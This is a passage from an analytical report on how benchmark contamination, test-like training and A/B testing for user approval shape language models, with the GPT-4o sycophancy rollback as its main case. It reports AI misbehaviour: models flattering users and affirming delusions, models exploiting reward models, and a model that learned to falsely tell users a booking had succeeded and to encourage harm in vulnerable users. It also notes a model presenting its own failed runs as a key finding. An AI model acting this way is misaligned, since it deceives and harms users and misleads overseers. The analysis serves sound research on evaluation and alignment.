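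Kaggle's competitions allow a more direct check because they score entries on two sets of data. Entrants can submit repeatedly and see their scores on the first set, but the organisers use the second only once, to decide the winner. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared the two scores across more than a hundred competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

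This record is reassuring about test reuse, but less so for today's benchmarks, many of which are small. If a model gets a fraction p of n questions right, the random error in its score has a standard deviation of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of a 75% accuracy score on ImageNet's 50,000 photographs is 0.2 percentage points. For a score of 80% on 500 programming problems, it is 1.8 points, which leaves about nine times as much chance variation for a developer to select on by accident.

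### Practising the kind of problem on the test

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared more than fifty open base models released before and after November 2023. With the same amount of training computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and more than 15 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Either developers had found more efficient ways to train models, or they had trained the newer ones more on questions like these.

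To find out, the researchers gave every model the same extra training, using other multiple-choice questions for MMLU and other worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage over older ones at equal computation then almost disappeared. On two other tests, the newer models had no clear advantage in the usual format, where a model completes a sentence, but they pulled ahead when the researchers rewrote the questions as multiple choice. This suggests that part of what the newer models had learned was how to answer a question by picking a letter.

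Many newer models are still better than older ones, because they were also trained with far more computation, and that advantage remains when all the models have had the same preparation. Practice isn't cheating, since a model that has practised school mathematics really is better at it. But the extra 15 points aren't evidence of better reasoning in general.

Selection can produce this effect without anyone intending it. A developer who tries several mixtures of training data and keeps the one with the best benchmark scores will tend to choose mixtures with more test-like material. A search for leaked questions would not detect this. Giving every model the same preparation before testing would reveal it, which is the basis of tune-before-test, the remedy that Chen and colleagues analysed as a game.

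### The end of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before the human fix. It writes a change and passes if hidden tests run without failure. OpenAI curated the 500 problems in 2024 with the help of software engineers, and the benchmark became standard in model announcements.

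OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, all of which OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82. OpenAI had picked out the problems most likely to be faulty, so that rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed problems found in the audit make up roughly one in six of the full 500.

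Most of the flaws made the tests too strict. In one problem, the tests require a function called get_annotation, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In another, the description specifies one repair, but the tests check three.

Flaws like these reduce scores. If nobody could solve the 82 flawed problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, not far above the record of 80.9% at the time. But the flaws also reward memory, because a model trained on the human fix may reproduce the name the tests require. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. On one of them, its written reasoning referred to a later version of the software that had added the exact parameter the tests required. Some of the 31 solutions may have been good guesses, but all 31 together are worth 6.2 points, and the record had risen by only 6 points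 in the previous six months.

OpenAI then tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and a chat version of its own GPT-5.2 for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the problems and their solutions and had it question each model for 15 turns per problem, while another model judged how much the tested model remembered. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix, including the line numbers, when given only the problem's identifier. GPT-5 could have revealed the solutions in its questions, so OpenAI used a separate model to check for this and reviewed the published examples by hand.

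All three models had evidently seen some of the problems, and OpenAI adds that models are more likely to solve problems they have seen. The case for retiring the benchmark is strong, but the size of the inflation is unknown because OpenAI doesn't say how many problems were affected or estimate what the scores would be without them.

The replacement that OpenAI recommended, SWE-bench Pro, was little better. It is a harder test of the same type, but the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a second audit, in which AI agents working with a researcher judged 27.4% of the tasks broken and a panel of engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

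If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model can score at most 70% on the sound ones, so a score of 80.3% must include at least ten points from broken tasks. Some broken tasks have tests so loose that an incomplete fix passes, which the engineers gave as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. On others, models may have guessed an unstated requirement or remembered the original code. A developer who uses such a benchmark to choose between model variants is selecting partly for the ability to guess or remember.

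### New questions and private code

One way to measure contamination is to write new problems as hard as those in a public test and compare models' scores on the two sets. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Hugh Zhang and colleagues (2024) had people write about 1,200 such problems to match GSM8K. Some model families scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems. The models whose scores fell most tended to be those that assigned the highest probability to GSM8K's text, as one would expect if they had seen it in training. The strongest models of the day lost little or nothing. Memorised answers were a modest part of the scores and mattered most for weaker models.

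For programming, the drop may be larger. Scale AI built some of SWE-bench Pro's tasks from private start-ups' code and kept them secret. When it released the benchmark in 2025, GPT-5 solved about 23% of the public tasks and 15% of the private ones. The private code may be harder, so contamination may not explain the eight-point gap. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) describes a test that uses only private company code, with tasks such as fixing billing and calculating taxes. The best of eight set-ups, built on Claude Fable 5.1, succeeded in 38.8% of its attempts, but the test has only ten tasks, so each counts for ten percentage points of the score.

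Companies that rank models have also started to hide more of their questions. Artificial Analysis, which combines many benchmarks into one index, raised the share of hidden tests from 20% to 45% in two updates within about a week of GPT-6 Astra's release. According to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 66 points to 61 before the updates and by 57 to 55 after the first, and the two tied at 53 after the second. The updates also replaced some tests with others of a different kind, including command-line tasks, which suited Astra. The change in scores therefore shows how much a five-point lead can depend on the choice of tests, but it doesn't show that Fable had memorised the public ones.

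Keeping a test secret doesn't fix flaws in its design, either. The research group Epoch AI reviews benchmarks for quality, and Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, list eight reviews from one round in October. One benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four lacked enough information for a verdict.

### Whether the gains carry over to real work

A clean, well-built test can still be a poor guide to how well a model will do a job. Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on the index in November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards.

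*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested these two models and four others on tasks from Epoch's own work. People graded the results by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two had scored almost the same on the index. No model met the full standard on any task.

That study's forerunner, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), published in October, found that GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both met 65% of the graders' criteria. Astra was then ahead on the index, so the mismatch was in the other direction. If the two rounds are comparable, OpenAI's newer model scored about five points higher than Astra on the index but no higher on Epoch's tasks. The tasks may have changed between rounds, so this comparison is only suggestive.

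The 17-point gap is also uncertain. The October study used 11 tasks. If the November study used about as many, and the difference between the two models varied across tasks with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be unlikely to arise by chance alone, but the true gap could easily be 5 points or 30.

In October GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that limited answer length so tightly that 22% of its runs returned nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many of Epoch's to imitate. Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that calls for judgement. Benchmarks consist mostly of the first kind because it is easy to grade.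 An AI grader might have missed the difference, since in November the models preferred their own output to better human work.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.2 on other tests of professional work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. Astra came first, although it was weak at software engineering. According to OpenAI's own figures, reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra also beat Fable by 5.5 points on a test of multi-step assignments and passed more than twice as many tasks on a legal benchmark. Hong's result therefore applies to the work of one research organisation and doesn't establish that Fable is better at real work in general.

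Users' opinions of Astra were just as divided. The blogger Zvi collected reactions in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and most were negative. At the media company Every, nobody on a team of 30 who tried it switched back to it. Its admirers included people with very hard mathematical problems. These are comments people volunteered, not survey results, but they are consistent with a model that is strong when the goal is clear and weaker at working out what someone wants.

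Real work also tends to have a stricter standard than a benchmark. On AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 long office projects, the leading model in June 2026 met every criterion on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. A model can score this low while meeting most of the criteria. If a task has 20 criteria and a model has an independent 85% chance of meeting each, it will meet all 20 only about 4% of the time. Whether such a model is useful depends on how easily a person can find and fix its average of three mistakes per task.

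Models have improved at paid work, though. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges consider an AI's work on a freelance project at least as good as a professional's. The best rate was 2.5% when the test came out, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, with later models still to come. Some of the increase came from better supporting software. Epoch dropped a simple charting task from its October study because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first try.

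Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such progress lags well behind what benchmarks predict. Naam cites company records showing that the length of task OpenAI's models could complete inside the company with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast from benchmark trends. This is good evidence against those forecasts but weaker evidence about the models, because staff may hand over messier work as models improve, in which case the success rate would understate the progress.

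### The evidence for a general ability

If scores were mostly contamination and practice, a model's result on one benchmark should say little about its result on the next. In fact the results agree closely. Researchers describe the pattern with a factor model, in which model i's score on benchmark j is

$$s_{ij} = a_j + b_j\,g_i + u_{ij}$$

Here g is the model's general ability, a is how hard the benchmark is, b is how strongly the benchmark depends on general ability, and u is everything specific to that model on that benchmark, including noise. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a single component accounted for about 80% of the variation in standard benchmark scores across dozens of open models. The 86% that Zhang and colleagues found after equal training is harder to dismiss, because unequal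 practice can't easily explain it.

So benchmarks do measure something that models share across tasks. It may not be quite the ability people care about. Most of these tests have short answers that a program can check, and a skill specific to such tests would also look like a general factor. Tests like Epoch's are useful partly because they are not of this kind.

The 80% also describes a wide range of models, from weak to strong. Suppose general ability accounts for 80% of the variance across all models, but its standard deviation within one group is only a quarter as large. Its variance in that group falls to a sixteenth, from 80 to 5, while the specific part stays at 20. General ability then explains only 20% of the differences within the group. A benchmark's maximum score also limits how far apart the top models can be. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark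 FrontierMath, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, so a better model could score at most two points higher.

The general factor and Epoch's 17-point gap are therefore compatible. Two models that tie on an index have about the same g, so any difference in their performance at work must come from the specific part. Benchmark scores are a good guide for a buyer choosing between a leading model and one from two years earlier, but not for a developer choosing among 27 variants of one base model, because their general ability hardly differs.

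## User feedback and A/B tests: the GPT-4o record

When several variants of a model score about the same on benchmarks, a developer can let its users decide between them. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and soon withdrew the update because it flattered users. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two accounts OpenAI published. In the second, much more detailed account, OpenAI describes users' approval affecting both the inner loop and the outer loop.

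### A reward for thumbs-up

OpenAI's update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own.

The feedback change belongs to the inner loop. ChatGPT users can rate an answer thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI used these ratings as an additional reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

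Changes that pass separate tests could still fail together, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main reward and gains 2 points on the thumbs reward. If the thumbs reward has weight w relative to the main reward, flattery changes the total by 2w − 1, so training encourages it only when w is above 0.5. If w starts at 0, two changes that each add 0.3 would do no harm separately, but together they raise w to 0.6, and the model starts to learn flattery.

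In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict thumbs clicks, and that this model was probably too easy to exploit. Lambert also quotes John Schulman, who worked with Gao and Hilton on overoptimization. Schulman thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as happens with both thumbs clicks and arena votes.

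Meta had similar trouble with chatbots that play characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *CharacterFlywheel* that users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, but seldom gave one to a clarifying question. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks would therefore learn to be effusive and to answer at length without first asking what the user wanted. Meta used its predictions of these clicks only to help rank candidate answers for its training data, not directly in reinforcement learning.

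### Why the tests passed the update

The decision to release the update belongs to the outer loop. OpenAI's benchmark results generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the company's pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy. Fortune pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, included an instruction not to flatter users. Some experienced staff who tried the update by hand said it felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

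Lambert has some sympathy for the decision. He estimates that OpenAI checks something like hundreds of signals before a release. Researchers are used to improving what they can measure, and it is hard to hold back a launch because of a feeling when nearly every number looks better.

But a hundred measurements give little protection if they all miss the same thing, and here two of the most important ones overlapped. The A/B test's metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the new reward had already trained the model to earn thumbs-up clicks. An A/B test can catch a flaw in a reward only if it measures something that the reward doesn't. In the earlier notation for a winning score, training had raised G, the gain specific to one test, and OpenAI then ran a version of that test.

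An average can also hide a flaw that is concentrated in one topic. Willison quotes a 2026 Anthropic study of how people ask Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. If relationships came up in 2% of all chats, and a new version raised the sycophancy rate in those chats from 25% to 50%, the rate across all chats would rise by only half a percentage point.

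OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. As well as paying compliments, the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt. It began restoring an earlier version on Monday and finished about a day later.

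A weekend of general use revealed sycophancy that the A/B test had not, perhaps because users in a test see only their own conversations. They may recognize a compliment as a defect only when they see many other people post the same one online. The sycophancy may also have been building up for some time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the "last couple of" updates had made the model too sycophantic, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

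### Whether OpenAI was selecting for return visits

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a later New York Times investigation of the launch. Daily and weekly return rates had become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The version OpenAI released, labelled "HH" internally, won its A/B tests because users came back more often. The team responsible for the model's tone warned that HH was too sycophantic, but management approved the release.

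This conflicts with part of OpenAI's account. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. If so, the company missed a trait it already wanted to avoid, and a better test would have prevented the launch. But if the newspaper is right, the company knew about the trait and based its decision on the return rate, so a better test might not have changed the outcome.

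Lambert, writing before the investigation, considered the update a mistake in training and testing. Many respected people in the field thought OpenAI had done it on purpose. But people who train model behaviour at several AI labs told Lambert that retention, or how many users keep coming back, "isn't remotely on their radar". This may well be true, but retention could still shape the models. If the people who choose which version to release look at return rates, they will tend to pick versions that bring users back, whatever the trainers intended.

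In August 2025 OpenAI said that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether users had done what they came for. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025) adds that the company tracks whether people come back each day, week or month, and treats regular visits as a sign that they find ChatGPT useful. Return visits are probably a better proxy for usefulness than time spent, since they don't penalise a quick, good answer. But people also return to things that are bad for them. In research by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, extended daily use was correlated with worse outcomes for users, though people who were already unhappy may have used ChatGPT more.

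Commercial pressure continued after the withdrawal. In October 2025, according to The Decoder's summary, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition, and the company aimed to raise daily users by 5% by year's end. In December Altman sent staff a "code red" memo, which the Wall Street Journal obtained. Citing the newspaper's coverage, Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman wanted "better use of user signals" and thought OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena. Tangermann takes this to mean more engagement, even if it makes the models more sycophantic. The quoted phrase could also mean using the signals more carefully.

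### Chatbots chosen for engagement

Makers of companion apps have been more open about selecting for engagement. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes a system on the Chai platform that used a reward model, trained on records of users' behaviour, to score possible replies and reject those with low scores. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, the system made conversations up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%. *Blending Is All You Need* (2024) also compares chat models by retention and by the average time each visitor spends with them.

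Meta's record is the most detailed. Nie and colleagues built 15 versions of the character chatbot from the company's Llama 3.1 model between January 2024 and April 2025. They typically gave a new version to 10% of traffic and the current one to another 10%, and compared the two groups over a week. They measured breadth, or how regularly people engaged with the chatbots at all, and depth, or how much the people who engaged used them. Seven of the eight versions that followed the public launch in July 2024 improved both, and the largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

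Meta used these tests to choose training methods as well as models. Nie and colleagues trained two models from the same checkpoint and data with different reinforcement-learning algorithms. One algorithm's model produced 1.52% more breadth, and Meta switched to that algorithm.

Some of the rise in engagement came from new features, such as characters that could generate images. The chatbots' manner also changed. Between the first version and the last, the share of answers with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy answers became about 30% less common. The chatbots also refused fewer harmless requests. Users have good reasons to want some of these changes, and Meta's staff deliberately worked on several of them. Nie and colleagues don't report how often the chatbots flattered people or agreed with false beliefs, so we can't tell from their data whether selecting for engagement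 made the chatbots sycophantic.

The chatbots were worse than the original Llama model at some harder tasks. Version 7, the last before the public launch, scored 50.5% on a test of difficult mathematics, compared with 68.0% for the Llama model, and 66.6% on short programming tasks, compared with 86.0%. The first rounds of training on casual chat probably caused most of the decline, rather than repeated selection, because most benchmark scores held steady or rose between versions 2 and 7. Programming scores, however, did fall over the later rounds.

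Version 12 was the one that failed. A reward model trained on public conversations scored its answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with the usual 50–65%. A second reward model, trained on internal conversations, did so only 43.7% of the time. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use rose sharply. Training had exploited the first reward model's errors, much as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. Meta now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

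In this case the A/B test caught the problem because it measured how people behaved, while the reward model only predicted which answers they would prefer. But the test caught it only because users engaged less, so version 12 would have passed if it had learned to flatter people into talking for longer.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a test close to a controlled experiment. The researchers trained three versions of a chatbot that gave different weight to predicted "Love" reactions, and randomly assigned users to them. Each version answered at least a million prompts. The versions that gave these predictions more weight received more Love reactions, seemingly mainly because the model's personality had changed. This fits laboratory evidence that training for approval changes behaviour. The version with the most weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily.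 It may have learned that people react warmly when they say goodbye, a bias that Nie and colleagues also found in thumbs-up clicks.

### New launch rules, and users who wanted GPT-4o back

After the April 2025 failure, OpenAI promised to treat deception, invented facts, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the model's A/B test looked good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would give hands-on trials more weight. Its earlier rules dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Nine days before the rollout, OpenAI had dropped mass manipulation from the risks it assessed before a release, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

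A veto removes variants that flatter users more than some limit, and an A/B test then picks a winner from the rest. If users still prefer flattery, the winners will tend to fall just inside the limit. Any kind of flattery that the new tests don't detect can still spread.

The next large backlash came from users with the opposite complaint. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, saying it had made significant advances in minimising sycophancy, and many users found the new model cold. Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls their reaction the largest user backlash in the company's history, and Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, reports that it forced the company to bring GPT-4o back. GPT-4o remained available until February 2026, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT jugé “trop robotique”* (2026).

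This is a clear case of selection pressure on a disposition. GPT-4o's manner made some people attached to it, and their attachment kept it in service for about six more months. Altman told reporters that only "a very small percentage" of users had such relationships with a model. An A/B test weights all users about equally, but a protest gives more weight to those who care most, so a trait that matters a lot to a few people can survive even if the average user doesn't care about it.

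OpenAI also tried to separate warmth from harmful agreement. In October 2025 it brought back a warmer tone and a choice of personalities, according to The Decoder. That month it updated its default model with help from more than 170 mental-health experts. It reported a 65–80% drop in responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. A thumbs-up doesn't distinguish warmth from harmful agreement. But a model can be friendly without confirming a delusion, so a developer who measures the two separately can select for one and against the other.

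### Lawsuits, and what changed in 2026

Lawsuits make flattery more expensive for developers. Plaintiffs filed seven suits against OpenAI in California in early November 2025. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that Florida had sued in June and private plaintiffs had brought dozens of cases, but no court had yet established the states' allegations.

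The Arizona suit is about this kind of selection. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Arizona sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety concerns and consumer fraud* reports the state's claims that OpenAI concealed features that make ChatGPT "uniquely sycophantic", and that the design draws people in to maximise the time they spend on it. If the case goes to trial, internal records of A/B tests could become evidence. But lawsuits are much slower than A/B tests, which give a result in about a week. The states sued nearly 18 months after the update that made sycophancy a public issue.

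OpenAI has continued to remove habits that users may reward. In March 2026 it updated GPT-5.3 Instant to use fewer teasers, such as a promise that the user will "never believe" what comes next. TechRadar describes such phrases as designed to prolong a conversation. OpenAI hasn't said how the model acquired them, so it's unclear whether selection on usage produced them.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering for people on its free and cheapest plans. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that the main model for Plus and Pro subscribers did not change. That month OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, removing most of the detailed style rules and telling the models to adapt their tone to each person. This could help people who dislike compliments, but it could also increase flattery for those who enjoy it, and they may be the people flattery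 harms most.

Users still prefer flattering answers. Tom's Guide also describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, of how 11 models respond to personal dilemmas. The models took the user's side 49% more often than people did. The study's 2,400 participants preferred the flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

Even so, ChatGPT's behaviour has improved. OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that a team from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that the research organisation Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce possible delusions. So a company can reduce a trait that its users reward, at least when the trait is notorious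 and somebody measures it. Outsiders could better judge how firmly OpenAI does this in less notorious cases if the company published how often its launch rules had stopped a version that won its A/B test.

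## Experiments that train models to win over an audience

OpenAI changed several things at once in the GPT-4o update, so its records can't show how much of the flattery came from rewarding users' approval. In an experiment, researchers can train one model on an audience's choices and measure what changes. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did this with sales pitches, campaign speeches and social media posts.

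### Simulated shoppers, voters and readers

El and Zou used two open models with about 8 billion weights each, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3.1. The models wrote pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, short speeches for congressional candidates, and posts about news articles. El and Zou instructed them to write persuasively while staying faithful to the source.

The audience was also simulated. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character read two messages, commented on them and picked one. The characters saw only the messages, so they could not check them against a source.

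The researchers compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate whichever of two messages the majority preferred. Text feedback does the same and also trains the model to predict the characters' comments. Training used 1,024 products, candidates or articles, and the tests used another 1,024.

The trained models beat the originals in all 12 comparisons, though often narrowly. Qwen's posts did best, winning 57.5% of the choices after training on text feedback, while its sales pitches won only 50.1% or 50.5%, depending on the training method. GPT-4o then checked every message for misleading or harmful content.

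| Content flagged | Model | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in pitches | Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| | Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches | Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| | Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| "Disinformation" in speeches | Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| | Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
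| Unsafe encouragement in posts | Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| | Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| "Disinformation" in posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| | Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The rates rose in 18 of 20 cases. Qwen's disinformation rate rose by 188.6%, from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts, or about 31 more posts in every thousand. Llama's disinformation rate fell by 28.9% under the same training.

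In their abstract, El and Zou pair a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from differently trained versions of Llama. In the version with the 6.3% sales gain, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches. The abstract's election figures also combine results from different models, Llama and Qwen.

### How much the flagged messages show

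The "disinformation" check flags a message only if it contains a number or other quantitative claim that wasn't in the prompt. It would flag a correct figure that the model had learned elsewhere and miss a false non-quantitative claim. It does catch real errors, such as a post in which the trained model gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78. A separate check for misrepresentation flagged a pitch that described a watch case as silicone, a material the product description didn't mention.

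Many of the changes involve few messages. Qwen's 57% rise in misrepresentation after rejection fine-tuning is an increase from 9 to about 15 pitches out of 1,024. El and Zou ran each check three times, but that measures only the checker's consistency. A new set of messages, or a second training run, could give different results.

A repeat of the experiment gives some idea of this uncertainty. El and Zou replaced the characters with profiles listing age, sex, education, income, and urban or rural residence. When they measured the untrained models again, Qwen's rate of disinformation in posts was 2.70% instead of 1.66%, and Llama's was 5.86% instead of 7.78%. Llama's fall after training, from 7.78% to 5.53%, is not much larger than the difference between its two untrained rates.

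With the new audience, the trained models again won more often than the originals. Misrepresentation and populist language rose in all eight cases, but the other three measures rose in only five of 12. Populist language is therefore the best-supported change and one of the largest in percentage points. It is also the hardest to call misaligned, because a candidate may want a speech that promises to "fight for the people". El and Zou count it as misalignment because it oversimplifies issues and divides people, but they grant that it can reflect genuine public sentiment.

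El and Zou tested whether real people shared the simulated shoppers' taste by showing 38 people pitches for 49 products, written by Llama before and after text-feedback training. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated shoppers. The significance test treats the choices as independent, although many people judged the same pair. If the trained model's appeal varied between products with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the standard error would be about 2.7 points instead of 1.6. A result 6.2 points above an even split would still be unlikely to arise by chance.

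But deception can't explain most of that lead, because at a rate of 2.6%, only about one of the 49 pitches written after training would have been misleading. People must have preferred these pitches mainly for other reasons, such as style, and any extra deception was probably a side effect of learning to write that way.

### Learning which users reward harm

Training can have much worse effects when users reward harmful answers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip but the booking tool failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-down when told about the error, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

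In another setting, users talked to the model as if to a therapist, and some gave a thumbs-up when it approved of drug use or violence. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from their background descriptions and encourage them, while giving the others suitable advice. The descriptions implied that these users were gullible, but the result held when the researchers removed that cue.

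In an A/B test, this would look like a slight improvement in approval. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed it, because the model scored the same as it had before training.

Attempts to prevent the problem had mixed results. Williams and colleagues added conventional safety examples, up to 75% of the training data. The model's scores on the standard tests improved, but it remained harmful in the therapy setting. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often worked better. In the booking setting, though, the trained model stopped lying and began to talk users out of their trips, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

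The researchers chose settings where they expected the model to behave badly, and they instructed the simulated users to reward that behavior. The experiment therefore shows what a model can learn from such feedback, but not how often real users give it.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, later examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, looking for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's moral judgements and personal decisions. These conversations received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when users had acted against their own values, which they often said they regretted. Users apparently rate harmful conversations poorly when they notice the harm, but may otherwise rate them highly.

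This makes the feedback that Williams and colleagues simulated more plausible. It doesn't show that a deployed model has learned to target the people who give such feedback. It also doesn't show that users approved of a conversation because of its harmful part, since nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer.

### Whether people want more flattery

An audience can push a model towards flattery only if people prefer flattering answers. The Stanford study of personal dilemmas found that people preferred them to critical ones. In the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, the other as unreasonable and unjustified. The version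 published in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that people rated the flattering answers about 9% higher in quality and were 13% more inclined to use the model again. The experiment had no neutral version, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from liking flattery and how much from disliking criticism.

In a follow-up study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6% chose the flattering one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but seldom that its advice was the most objective. In a separate three-week experiment, people assigned to a flattering chatbot kept rating their conversations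 as more helpful than people assigned to a neutral one did.

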